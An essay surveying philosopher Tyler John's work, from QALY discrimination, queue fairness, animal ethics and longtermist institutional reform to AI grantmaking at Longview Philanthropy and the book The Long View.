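# Tyler John: from academic philosophy to AI grantmaking

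## Philosophical training and early work on health care and animals

Tyler M. John is a philosopher who became a grantmaker and an adviser to donors on artificial intelligence. His early papers are about hospital budgets, queues and the legal standing of chimpanzees. He spent years arguing in journals about how to divide scarce resources before he began advising wealthy donors. By 2026 he had written *The Foundation Layer*, a guide for donors who want to fund work on AI.

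Much of that later work grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and pandemics by asking how much good an extra dollar would do in each. The movement draws heavily on utilitarianism, the moral theory that one should bring about the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally, including that of animals who can suffer. But an effective altruist need not be a utilitarian, and only has to think that doing more good with the same money is better than doing less.

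Longtermism is the view that acting now to protect the interests of future generations, including distant ones, is particularly important. John summarized the argument for it in *Representing future generations*, a talk he gave early in the coronavirus pandemic. Humanity could last until the earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, so future people probably far outnumber those alive today. Distance in time matters no more morally than distance in space. So if anything done today can steadily improve the far future, its value will generally far exceed that of helping people now.

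John eventually went into philanthropic advising. Advisers look for promising organisations and recommend grants to donors, who decide whether to fund them.

Before his doctorate, John held a fellowship in the bioethics department of the Clinical Center at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where he worked with the staff bioethicists Joseph Millum and David Wasserman. The biographical note to their joint 2016 paper, *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, lists his interests at the time as the fair allocation of scarce resources and human obligations to animals. He began a PhD in philosophy at Rutgers University in New Jersey in autumn 2016.

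According to *Dr Tyler John*, a staff biography from his later employer Longview Philanthropy, John entered Rutgers on a Presidential Fellowship, which Longview says goes each year to the ten best-qualified applicants to the university's doctoral programmes. He wrote his dissertation on political philosophy and institutional design. As a doctoral student he was also a Global Priorities Fellow at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which funded his work on why governments neglect the future. Longview also lists him as a research affiliate of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group that studied how law could protect future generations.

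### The QALY trap

A health service with a fixed budget has to compare treatments such as hip replacements and liver transplants. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Analysts multiply the years a patient gains by a quality score, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead, then rank treatments by QALYs per unit of cost.

The QALY trap is a dilemma about how to score years lived with a disability. Suppose two patients will each live ten more years with treatment and die without it. One is otherwise in full health, so her ten years count as 10. The other has a disability, and each of his years is scored at 0.8, so his ten years count as 8. If the hospital can treat only one, the rule always gives her priority. Scoring every year at 1, with or without a disability, would give both patients a total of 10, but curing the disability would then count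 for nothing, because each year would be scored at 1 both before and after the cure.

John and colleagues show that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of unit. Saving a disabled person's life seems just as good as saving a healthy person's. Saving a disabled person's life and curing the disability seems better than only saving the life. Together, these judgments imply that saving and curing the disabled patient is better than saving the healthy one, even though both outcomes leave one person in full health. So at least one of four assumptions must be false: the equal value of saving lives, the value of cures, the equal value of identical outcomes, or the transitivity of "better than" (if A is better than B and B is at least as good as C, then A is better than C).

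Some philosophers accept the discrimination. Peter Singer and colleagues at Monash University argued in 1995 that a self-interested person who did not know which patient she was would want the hospital to save the healthy one. John and colleagues answer that she is really choosing between whole lives. Suppose both patients are 40 and would live to 80, and the disabled patient has a lifelong score of 0.55. If the hospital saves the disabled patient, the person's lifetime total is 44 QALYs if she is that patient and 40 if she is the healthy one. If it saves the healthy patient, those totals are 22 and 80. The average is higher when the healthy patient lives (51 against 42), but a cautious person might sensibly refuse to risk getting only 22.

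Beckstead and Ord reach Singer's conclusion by elimination in *Bubbles under the Wallpaper*. They argue that every way of setting priorities has some unpalatable consequence, and that this kind of discrimination is one of them. In a case from their related work, doctors can either give Alice 45 years of life blind or treat Beth, who could have 60 years blind or 35 in full health and firmly prefers the 35. Giving Alice the 45 years would pass over a larger benefit of the same kind to Beth, and giving Beth the 60 would override her wishes for no reason. The remaining option is to give Beth 35 sighted years, which prioritises a shorter sighted life over a longer blind one. John and colleagues object that there can be good reasons to choose the smaller benefit, for instance when it goes to someone worse off, and that failing to give Beth her favourite option violates her autonomy only if she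 already had a right to it.

Frances Kamm gives up transitivity instead, and here their counterexample is good. Emergency staff are about to toss a coin between a healthy patient and a chronically ill one, who both need the same treatment to live. A third patient arrives, also chronically ill, whom the treatment would both save and cure. Under Kamm's procedure, the staff send the first ill patient away and toss the coin between the other two. If the healthy patient wins, the patient they sent away has lost his chance because of a newcomer who received nothing.

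John and colleagues' preferred solution is moderate prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is over a whole life. In their example, Cecile and Roberto have both lived 40 years, and either would live 40 more with treatment. Cecile is in full health, while Roberto was born with a disease that halves his quality of life. Treating Cecile gives her a lifetime total of 80 QALYs and leaves Roberto with 20, while treating Roberto leaves each with 40. Treating Cecile produces more QALYs overall, but someone who gives enough weight to the worse off will treat Roberto. If treatment would give Roberto only four more years, worth 2 QALYs, Cecile should get it on this view.

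If the value of a life rises with the logarithm of its QALYs, the two splits are equally good, because 80 times 20 equals 40 times 40. The tie holds whatever Roberto's quality score, as long as it has been constant and the two patients match in age and years to gain. Under this weighting, disability makes no difference to such choices, and any steeper weighting favours Roberto. John and colleagues do not settle on a weighting. They acknowledge that people who agree on helping the worse off disagree about how much, and they cite a Norwegian proposal as a sign that a health system could adopt such weights.

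They accept that their view is harsher on some patients. Roberto gets extra priority because his life has already gone worse. Someone who developed rheumatoid arthritis last month has the same reduced prospects but little past hardship to offset them, so she gets lower priority. Although the paper is about hospital budgets, they already make a longtermist argument in passing. They argue that utilitarians could accept the scheme because reducing inequality would almost certainly have good effects on the far future, which ought to concern utilitarians much more than present distributions do.

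In *Cost-Effectiveness and the Avoidance of Discrimination in Healthcare* (2022), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that the usual statement of the problem, including the one given by John and colleagues, compares the wrong things. Cost-effectiveness depends on the extra QALYs that money buys, and disabled patients sometimes gain more from treatment than others do. This is right in general but has less force in the transplant cases, where the untreated patient dies and the extra QALYs are simply the rest of the patient's life. Lippert-Rasmussen also objects to giving extra weight to QALYs that people gain while disabled, since this could favour a smaller benefit to a person at a disabled stage of life over a larger one to the same person at another stage. That objection doesn't apply to John and colleagues, because they weight whole lives. But Lippert-Rasmussen notes that weighting whole lives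 makes benefits to old people count for even less than they do on unweighted QALYs.

In *Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism*, Anders Herlitz (2018) argues against adding up QALYs over a lifetime. He says that doing so assumes a given period of ill health always makes the same difference to how well off someone is, however good and bad periods are distributed within a life or across other people's lives. He is criticising a general position close to that of John and colleagues. They have a partial defence, since they use QALYs only for ease of presentation and care about lifetime well-being more broadly, but they still need some way of judging a whole life.

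The debate continues in Nielsen's *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (2025), which proposes that health systems may be more justified in counting differences in how long patients will live than differences in how good their lives will be, because nobody has the authority to judge from outside how much a disability diminishes someone's interest in living. If he is right, the 0.8 itself is suspect, and compensating for it afterwards is the wrong fix.

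### When waiting should count

Organ registries, public housing offices and intensive care units give weight to how long people have waited, and philosophers had said little about why. *First Come, First Served?* (John and Millum 2020) argues that waiting does not in itself give anyone a stronger claim.

They argue for this with examples. If a shopper with two items cuts in front of a shopper with a full cart, the first saves five minutes and the second waits one minute longer. Most people with the full cart would be furious, even though total waiting falls. Their anger looks like evidence of a right to be served in order, but the same people accept express lanes, which also let shoppers with few items leave first to reduce total waiting. British passengers expect to board a bus in order of arrival, an expectation that would baffle people in many parts of the United States. And if frightened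 citizens started queuing for a flu drug before the government had decided how to distribute it, the government would not be obliged to serve them in that order.

On their account, the line cutter violates a duty of fairness they take from John Rawls, which requires people who benefit when others follow the rules of a shared scheme to follow them too. The line cutter reaches the ticket machine without fighting through a mob because everyone else is standing in line. Philosophers usually invoke this duty to explain why citizens should obey the law. Critics object that nobody can decline the benefits of living under a state, but this objection doesn't apply to queues, because anyone can decline to join one. The duty holds only where a reasonably just queue already exists, so it can't settle whether a hospital should set one up.

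John and Millum point out that queues are fast, because staff can serve the first person who turns up without waiting to assemble everyone for a lottery. Queues can also spread the waiting evenly. Suppose two new patients need a kidney each day, one kidney arrives each day, and everyone deteriorates at the same rate. Served in order, the first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth trade places, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3. The total is nine days either way, but the squared distances from the average add up to 9.5 instead of 5.5. (John and Millum call these figures variances. Strictly they are sums of squares, though the ranking is the same.) Holding kidneys back until everybody had waited three days would make the waits equal, but it would help nobody and hurt five of the six.

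All this assumes that a day's wait is equally bad for each patient. Kidney patients differ in how well they match a given organ, so John and Millum favour mixed systems, in which waiting time settles the choice among people with roughly equal claims.

John and Millum argue that a queue can be fair for the same reasons as a lottery, which many philosophers consider the only fair way to choose between equal claimants. They say a coin toss is fair because the person tossing it has no reason to expect either side to win, and because nothing fixed about the claimants decides the result. A queue can meet both conditions, as when people line up for tea after a meeting and nobody knows beforehand who will get there first. In practice queues often fail them, and critics such as Norman Daniels and Govind Persad have pointed out that wealthy and well-connected people tend to get in line sooner. John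 and Millum concede this but say the rich can manipulate lotteries too, citing Americans who register for an organ in several places at once. The example is awkward because those patients exploit waiting lists, not lotteries. John and Millum are more convincing when they point out that a health service can help disadvantaged patients join the list earlier, or replace a physical queue with a virtual one.

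### Animals and carbon offsets

Much of John's early work is about animals, though he later left animal advocacy for AI. In a 2017 chapter listed on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, he, Blake Hereth and Shawn Graves argue that a perfectly loving God would bring every sentient animal to heaven.

The more central piece is a 2020 chapter with the philosopher Jeff Sebo on consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their outcomes. Critics say these theories give animals too little protection. Under the "logic of the larder", eating farmed animals is fine if they have good lives, because demand for meat brings more such animals into existence. Under the "logic of the logger", exterminating wild animals is fine if they mostly suffer, because it prevents more such lives. John and Sebo reply that a society that treats animals as food or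 as a nuisance teaches its members to disregard them, and that a policy of killing only when it improves overall outcomes is easy to abuse. Consequentialists therefore have reason to behave much as believers in animal rights do, though not in every case. This argument bases the protection of animals on facts about human psychology, which a defender of rights would probably find too weak a basis.

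John also supported court cases on behalf of animals. In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American legal group, petitioned a New York court for habeas corpus, a remedy against unlawful detention, on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a cage in a shed. His owners were breaking no animal welfare law. The group brought a similar case for another chimpanzee, Kiko. In 2018 John was one of 17 philosophers behind a brief supporting the two chimpanzees, and he co-wrote a book, *Chimpanzee Rights*, that grew out of the case. The philosophers argued that none of the four conceptions of a "person" in the earlier rulings could include all humans and exclude all other animals without being arbitrary. PhilArchive also lists two briefs he co-signed, in 2020 and 2021, for Happy, an elephant whom the group wanted to move from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary.

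The New York courts denied relief to Tommy and Kiko, and a Bronx court later relied partly on those decisions when it also denied relief to Happy. In June 2022 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled against her by five votes to two.

In *The Moral Inefficacy of Carbon Offsetting* (2024), John, Amanda Askell and Hayden Wilkinson consider travellers who know that flying harms others but fly anyway, believing that buying an offset makes the flight permissible. Some philosophers had defended such travellers on the grounds that the offset reverses the effects of the emissions. John and his co-authors argue that in practice it does not, because the flight still causes harm and the people who benefit from the offset are not the people the flight harms.

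## Proposals for representing future generations in government

As a doctoral student, John spent several years looking for ways to reduce political short-termism, the excessive priority that governments give to near-term benefits over larger later ones. As an example, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* (2023), he cites studies in which spending on disaster preparation brought 6 to 15 times as much benefit as the same spending on relief. The world still spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on relief.

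In November 2019 John posted *Institutions for Future Generations* on the Effective Altruism Forum, listing 33 possible remedies and asking readers for more. Very few of the ideas were his own, and he warned that many might turn out to be bad. They ranged from modest changes, such as longer election cycles, to near-utopian ones, such as Bruce Tonn's Court of Generations, in which the US Supreme Court and a citizen from each state would judge whether present society was threatening future generations. John planned to rate each idea on its long-run effect, political feasibility, symbolic value and how easily short-term interests could take it over.

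Sam Hilton, who was working on similar reforms in the British Parliament, replied with more than 25 further ideas. He also urged John to rate the evidence that a policy works, and John agreed. Another reader suggested giving every citizen a security that would pay out in 2119 based on how much people then approved of the previous century's decisions. A third pointed out that holders would vote for a high payout and the people funding it would vote for a low one, whatever they thought of those decisions. John later tried to use pensions to solve much the same problem.

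The list had grown to about 40 by March 2020, when John gave his talk on representing future generations. In the talk he sorted the causes of short-termism into three groups. Epistemic causes are gaps and errors in people's knowledge. Voters, for instance, judge politicians on the recent past because speculating about the future takes more effort. Motivational causes make people care less about the future. Politicians who favour their friends and family, for example, favour the living, because nobody meets the people who live after them. Institutional causes stop even informed and well-meaning politicians from acting, as when a leader who imposes burdens now for later benefits loses the next election. The distinction matters because better forecasts won't help a politician who already knows what to do but would lose office for doing it.

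### Four reforms with William MacAskill

William MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism who wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book on longtermism. John's 2019 post took MacAskill's proposal to weight votes by age as its starting point, and MacAskill was one of two people who suggested to John that officials' pensions might depend on performance. John and MacAskill wrote a working paper, *Longtermist institutional reform* (2020), and a shorter piece for general readers. The paper became a chapter of *The Long View* (2021), a book John edited with Natalie Cargill.

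John and MacAskill first propose that governments set up research institutes to report on long-term trends, summarise existing research for legislators and estimate the effects of policies. Archivists would record who supported which policies and what resulted. The proposal is mainly meant to remedy ignorance, though they hope that public reports would also shame politicians into acting. Singapore has a Centre for Strategic Futures in the prime minister's office, and a committee of the Finnish parliament serves as a think tank on long-term matters. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when Congress abolished it. The office produced 750 studies, and in a 1990 survey 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful. According to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

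That is decent evidence that such an office can be useful, but it doesn't show that Congress planned further ahead because of it. The office's closure also counts against John and MacAskill's view that institutions without formal powers are more likely to survive, because the office had none, although it did last 23 years.

Posterity impact assessments would require legislators to study how a proposed law would affect future people. John and MacAskill want them for any law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. Like the environmental assessments that many governments already require, they would inform politicians and give them a reason to use the information. The penalty for a harmful bill could be embarrassment or something stronger, such as an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. The nearest precedent was a bill that Lord Bird, co-founder of *The Big Issue*,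 had put before the UK Parliament. It would have required public bodies to assess how policy changes would affect future generations at least 25 years ahead, or explain why they need not. In his talk, John praised the bill but objected to any fixed period, because politicians could delay the harm until just after it ended.

He also conceded that assessments might slow government down. A reader commenting on *Paper summary*, a 2023 forum digest of the chapter, thought the National Environmental Policy Act, the US law behind environmental assessments, was now harming the environment by delaying clean infrastructure. The reader worried that posterity assessments could also become counterproductive. This worry is hard to dismiss, since nobody can check a forecast for 2150 and an opponent can always ask for another study.

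A futures assembly is a citizens' assembly chosen by lot to represent future generations. In the 2021 version, 50 to 250 people would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary, hear from experts and advise the government. This mainly addresses institutional causes, because members would not need to win elections or please donors. Ireland's 2016 citizens' assembly led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it shaped the country's climate plan. These cases show that ordinary people can deliberate well about questions that affect them, but no government had tried an assembly that spoke only for people who do not exist yet.

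The boldest proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Both houses would have to pass every law. A lottery would choose the members, some of them from among experts, and their pensions would depend on how things turned out decades later. The house would address both weak motivation and bad incentives, but John and MacAskill call it speculative. The closest precedents are discouraging. Israel's commissioner for future generations lasted from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary's from 2008 to 2012, and John and MacAskill blame the offices' strong powers for their closure. A reader of the 2019 post also expected the wrong people to gain control of powerful bodies, since people could invoke future generations to justify either halting or maximising resource use.

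John favors starting with weak institutions and letting them change attitudes. He defended this approach in a reply to *Representing future generations in the political process*, a 2020 post by Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering. Baumann had raised the objection, without fully endorsing it, that such institutions are unnecessary if people care about the future and impossible if they don't. John replied that the same reasoning would count against giving women the vote or banning discrimination, and he cited evidence that legal reform changes what people find acceptable. The comparison is limited because future people, unlike the women who sought the vote, can't campaign for themselves.

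### The dissertation

John completed his doctorate in 2022 with the dissertation *Chronopolitanism*. Longtermists had mostly based their arguments on the total welfare of future people and concentrated on preventing human extinction. John, who described himself as a classical utilitarian in his reply to Baumann, wanted to broaden both the moral case for longtermism and the actions it recommended.

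The opening chapter is about political legitimacy, or what gives a state the right to rule. John argues that the most promising existing theories imply that states owe duties of legitimacy to future generations as well as to present citizens. In the chapter on youth, he makes the related argument that future citizens will live under today's laws and with the consequences of today's decisions, but have no say in them. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that anyone alive can speak for future citizens. He takes up this problem in the second chapter, where he rejects giving the young more power and instead proposes a system of delayed rewards.

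In the third chapter, John returns to animals and considers whether taking them more seriously today might lead people's descendants to treat other kinds of minds better for a very long time. He finds the idea promising at first, but concludes that it depends on highly controversial claims about consciousness, whether changes in values last, and how one moral attitude affects another.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023) define "institutional longtermism" in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* as the view that very long-term effects should count significantly when we evaluate institutions. They argue that the usual case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals.

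### Would more power for the young help?

The simplest version of MacAskill's age-weighted voting would give people aged 18 to 27 six votes each, according to Marginal Revolution's *Age-Weighted Voting?* (2019). Younger people have longer to live with the results of policy, so they should care more about the future. In the comments on his 2019 post, John defended some of the evidence for this, though he called the question open. He changed his mind after reading more of the evidence.

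Psychologists measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. John cites five studies in which older people were less patient, six in which they were more patient and three that found no relationship between age and patience. Many of these studies used delays of under a year, which reveal little about how life expectancy affects patience, but the three with delays of ten years or more also had conflicting results.

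Votes are more direct evidence. Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues studied 305 Swiss referenda and found that old and young voters tended to favour their own interests. John points out that most of these votes concerned immediate interests, such as schools, unemployment and end-of-life care. On environmental questions, which do involve the long term, a 20-year-old was 10 per cent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the green side. Reweighting votes by age would move the overall result by only a fraction of that, though John allows that a small shift could sometimes decide energy policy.

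Alan Jacobs and J. Scott Matthews asked 1,213 Americans about a hypothetical reform of Social Security, the US public pension system. It would raise taxes and cut benefits for 5 or 40 years to avoid much larger increases and cuts afterwards. Age made no discernible difference to support for the reform. People opposed it mainly because they doubted that it would work or that later politicians would keep the bargain. This was one survey about one policy, but it suggests that trust affects support for such reforms more than age does.

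### Retrospective accountability

John himself proposes rewarding decision-makers later according to how well their decisions served future people. He sets out the proposal most fully in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. A lottery picks an assembly of 100 to 600 citizens, balanced to match the population, for a single term of three to five years. They earn about as much as national legislators. They spend roughly the first year learning the job and judging the assembly that sat 30 years earlier, and then advise the government on policy. Thirty years later, another assembly judges them and sets a bonus on their pensions.

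To give the later judges a reason to be honest, part of their own bonus depends on how well they judged. The assembly of 2060 judges the assembly of 2030, knowing that the assembly of 2090 will review its verdict. In an appendix, the economist Charlotte Siegmann derives the condition for these incentives to work, γ < 1 − δ. Here γ is the value a judge gets from giving someone else a dollar, as a fraction of the value she gets from a dollar of her own, and δ is the share of a future dollar's value that she loses to impatience, the risk of dying first and the risk that the scheme will have ended. A judge must therefore value the prospect of a dollar in 30 years more than giving one away now.

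Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana sits in the 2030 assembly, Ben in 2060 and Chloe in 2090. Ana can back either a popular tax cut or sea walls that will matter late in the century. Backing the sea walls would lose her goodwill worth $20,000 to her. She values a dollar paid in 30 years at 25 cents today, so a bonus paid then must be at least $80,000 to make up for the loss.

Suppose she backs the tax cut anyway. Ben should give her nothing, but he enjoys being generous with public money. Each dollar he hands over is worth 10 cents to him, so paying Ana the full bonus is worth $8,000 to him. To outweigh that, he needs to expect $32,000 from Chloe for judging honestly. Chloe is tempted to pay Ben however he judges, but expecting $12,800 from the next assembly is enough to stop her. Each bonus is 40 per cent of the one before. If the judges got 30 cents of pleasure per dollar instead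 of 10, each bonus would have to be 20 per cent larger than the last, and the scheme would become unaffordable.

If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, nobody will review its verdicts. It can then lose its incentive to judge fairly, which can weaken the incentive for the assembly before it, and so on back through the chain. John thinks the system could still work if people trusted the final judges to be fair, as they trust juries, but he prefers a chain with no known end.

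John acknowledges that even an endless chain has a weakness. Siegmann's result shows that each assembly will do what it expects the next one to reward, which could be anything. For example, assemblies could pay one another full bonuses for serving their own generations. John expects better, because people tend to follow the mandate of their office and because voters would abolish a corrupt assembly. But voters would presumably abolish it for failing *them*, which gives it a reason to look 30 years ahead rather than 300. He thinks the scheme might extend horizons to between a hundred and a thousand years, but is very unlikely to extend them to a million. He hopes that much of what helps people in a thousand years, such as knowledge and human survival, will also help people much later.

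Judging what an assembly achieved would be difficult too. It only gives advice, so its judges would have to work out what the government would have done without it. John would give them archivists, experts and targets that each assembly sets for itself, such as for carbon dioxide levels or the size of nuclear arsenals. He leaves open whether they should judge decisions by their results or by what was knowable at the time. In Siegmann's model, members whose policies can't be assessed get the bonus anyway, so if Ben could recognise a short-sighted policy only half the time, Ana's bonus would have to double to $160,000. *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism* raises a deeper doubt, drawing on Ruth Chang's claim that many options are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other. If that is true of long-term policies, there may be no single scale on which to set a bonus.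 John leaves each assembly to choose its values through deliberation.

In the model, each assembly also acts as one person. In a real assembly of 300, each member bears the full consequences of casting an unpopular vote but has little effect on the shared record that later judges will reward. This gap seems more serious than the ones John discusses, and paying members bonuses for their individual votes would make the judging even harder.

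The scheme would most likely fail by being repealed. If Ana thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of lasting 30 years, a future dollar would be worth less than ten cents to her, and the condition would not be met with the numbers above. John would keep the assembly's powers weak so that politicians have less reason to abolish it, and would have the state promise that special auditors will pay the bonuses even if the assembly is abolished. But nobody would judge those auditors, so they would have to be trusted, as a final assembly would.

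John also relies mainly on the assembly's weak powers to answer concerns about democratic legitimacy. The assembly is unelected, but it mostly advises, and parliament can abolish it. If it had the power to delay laws, courts or a large majority of legislators could overrule it. In the chapter on youth, John proposes a version for voters under 40, who are more likely to live to collect their bonuses. That excludes most older citizens. He defends unequal power between age groups partly by arguing that everyone gets a turn at being young. A general assembly avoids this exclusion, but many of its members couldn't expect to be alive in 30 years and would have to care about the bonus for their heirs' sake.

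Nobody has tried the scheme. In *Follow up on institutions for future generations* (2023), John released his unfinished research notes and said he didn't expect to return to the project. He had found little strong research and few success stories, and thought the work was less valuable than he had expected. The best measures he knew of were fairly technocratic, such as lowering the rate at which governments discount future benefits and bringing more technical expertise into government. He still hoped that economists and political scientists would work on the design problems, but he thought extra money and effort would do more good in policy on existential risks, especially those from AI.

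## The Long View and AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy

John already worked for Longview Philanthropy, which could steer money towards those risks. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018 to help rich people do as much good as possible with their donations. According to Longview's *Natalie Cargill*, she had been a barrister in London and had worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council. She has said she wasn't achieving much for the rights of women and girls, and that people with large sums to give away felt overwhelmed about where to start.

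Longview Philanthropy offers its services to donors who give more than $1 million a year, according to its website, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. They can directly fund the projects it recommends or pay into one of its own funds. The advice is free, and Longview earns no commission on the grants it recommends, because other donors cover its costs. The Effective Altruism Forum's profile, *Longview Philanthropy*, lists several of them, including Justin Rockefeller and Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy recommended about $4 million for Longview's running costs in 2023, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — General Support*, and lists a further $16 million in October 2024. Longview has therefore taken about $20 million from a single funder with firm views on which causes matter most, and a donor who doubts those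 views would want a second opinion.

### How Longview chooses grants

Longview looks for large, neglected problems where money could make quick progress. Before the coronavirus pandemic, for example, it sought out projects to speed up vaccine production. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how staff draw up a long list of projects with help from outside experts and investigate the most promising ones in two stages. In the first stage, they ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, what would happen without it, how competent the people are, and how the project might fail or do harm. In the second, they settle the open questions, set the budget and write down concrete predictions.

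Longview recommends a grant only if at least two staff members consider it exceptional. The donor receives a written report with numerical predictions and the strongest argument against the grant. If the donor agrees, Longview checks the recipient's governance and legal registration before the money is sent. Staff then check in regularly, compare the results with what they expected and ask whether they would make the same grant again. Renewing a grant requires a new investigation.

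This procedure is sensible in principle, because written predictions make it harder to explain away a failure afterwards. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, checked how it worked in practice. He did the evaluation for Giving What We Can, a group that helps donors choose effective charities. He saw at least some of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations, thought that staff were following the process, and recommended the fund. However, he saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, which is little evidence of how well it rejects bad ideas.

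Giving What We Can had also started the fund and written its publicity, and its researchers spent only about ten working days on each organisation they evaluated. Townsend acknowledges all this, and adds that he can't publish the details of individual grants and that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

### The book

By 2021, John was head of research at Longview Philanthropy and still a doctoral candidate at Rutgers. *The Long View*, the book of essays he edited with Cargill that year, gives him both titles. According to his later Longview staff biography, he finished his dissertation before joining, but he did not complete his doctorate until 2022. The biography gives no starting date and may refer only to his later post.

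Cargill and John wrote for policymakers and philanthropists who might want to protect future generations. The book's four parts make the case for longtermism, propose changes to government, describe particular dangers, and call for a culture of longer-term thinking. John's chapter with MacAskill on political reform is in the second part.

Cargill and John begin their introduction, "Matter that Matters", with the first conscious animals, which appeared some 500 million years ago. As far as anyone knows, consciousness has arisen only on Earth. The universe could stay warm enough for life for more than a million trillion years, and what people do now may decide whether conscious life dies out, survives under a tyrant or flourishes. They conclude that philanthropists have the power and the duty to influence which of these happens.

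*The Long View* emphasizes how rare consciousness is, comparing it with gold. But rarity shouldn't matter to a utilitarian like John, who values a pleasure the same however many others there are. The argument depends on how much conscious life there could be and whether anyone can predictably affect it.

Hilary Greaves, MacAskill and Elliott Thornley take up both questions in the second chapter. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another billion years, with ten billion people living in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. If £1 billion of grants lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent, it would save the equivalent of a billion lives, or one life per pound. They estimate that the best available short-term charities save about four lives per £10,000. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.001 per cent is an assumption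 that nobody has a good way to measure. If the grants had no effect, or sped up something dangerous, the large number of future people would not make them worthwhile.

Cargill's own chapter is about the moral circle, the imaginary line around those whose welfare people value for its own sake. Her main example is John Howard, an eighteenth-century landowner whom French privateers had once captured and thrown into a dungeon. As High Sheriff of Bedfordshire, he found prisoners in heavy irons who had to pay their jailers for their keep. Jailers often kept those who couldn't pay locked up long after they had been acquitted. Howard inspected jails across England and Wales and took his evidence to the House of Commons, and Parliament passed two reform acts. He then inspected the jails again and found that they weren't complying. He spent £30,000 of his own money on the cause, about £3.5 million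 today.

Cargill argues that moral progress of this kind isn't automatic. When people took up farming, the circle widened from small bands to whole regions, but farming also brought class hierarchies and wars over property. She finds a clear trend towards inclusion only in the last three centuries, and credits much of it to campaigners and their donors, such as the brothers who funded the American Anti-Slavery Society. She argues that today's philanthropists should likewise take risks on neglected causes. She thinks future people deserve particular attention because they can't vote, trade or protest.

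Most of her examples are successes. She concedes that nobody knows how many prison reformers failed before Howard, but says his success would have justified millions of attempts. That holds only if the failed attempts used few resources and did no damage. Unlike a donor trying to help people in the year 2500, Howard could go back to the jails to see whether his reforms had worked.

Several contributors came from politics. Lord Bird wrote about the future generations bill he had put before Parliament. Lord Kerslake, a former head of the civil service, and the archivist Christine Wagg praised the philanthropist George Peabody, whose housing for the London poor had outlasted him by more than a century. Kerslake chaired the trust that runs the housing. Lord Browne wanted insurers to do more about climate risk. Sam Hilton, who had commented on John's list of institutions in 2019, described a parliamentary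 group for future generations that had recruited 75 parliamentarians with the equivalent of one full-time employee for a year. Hiski Haukkala, a Finnish professor, recalled that his country's foreign ministry hired him to think about the long term, but his colleagues soon had him working on more urgent business.

Only one of the eleven chapters is wholly about AI. It is by Amanda Askell, who was a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic and also wrote with John on carbon offsets. She argues that AI might eventually do any intellectual work that people do, and that its makers can't fully predict how it will behave because they train it on examples instead of programming each step. For instance, they could block a list of offensive words in a model that writes children's stories, but the model could still write that ugly people shouldn't be allowed to have children.

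Askell asks for three kinds of work that would be useful however AI develops:

- Governments, universities and companies should measure what AI can do at economically important tasks, and keep track of accidents, misuse and lost jobs.
- Funders should pay for independent safety research, and developers should test their systems, release them gradually and protect them from theft.
- Companies and governments should agree on minimum safety standards.

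She explains the need for common standards as a collective action problem. Each company might prefer a world in which everyone spends more on safety, but a company that does so alone may lose the market to a faster rival. Governments face the same problem, since an AI system built in one country can do damage in another. Her argument is sound but incomplete, because she doesn't explain who would enforce the standards. She also works for one of the companies that would have to follow them.

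### Grants on AI

In May 2022, according to an earlier version of the EA Forum profile, Longview had three core areas: existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), research into global priorities, and institutions for future generations, which was John's subject. Longview has since narrowed its programme to AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. John moved in the same direction, becoming programme officer for emerging technology governance. His staff biography says he led Longview's grantmaking in that field, especially on AI.

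John advised philanthropists at Longview on over $60 million in grants, according to a biographical note to Clearer Thinking's *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian (with Tyler John)* (2025), a podcast interview he gave after leaving. That total covers biosecurity and long-term economic growth as well as AI.

Neither biography gives AI's share of the total or names any grants, so readers can't tell which organisations John backed, which he turned down, or whether the projects worked. The staff of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, later cited his record at Longview as a reason to support his independent work. This is evidence of a good reputation among funders, but it doesn't show whether his grants had good results.

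Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025. Michael Aird now leads its AI grantmaking, and its *About* page lists nine other people on his team.

### Why he moved from animals to AI

John explained the change in his 2025 Clearer Thinking interview with the mathematician Spencer Greenberg. As a utilitarian, he had wanted to work out systematically how to make the world as good as possible. He focused first on animals because there are so many of them and they cost so little to help. By his rough estimate, five cents could save an animal's life. He later turned to AI, increasingly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, because he thought the technology could shape the entire future.

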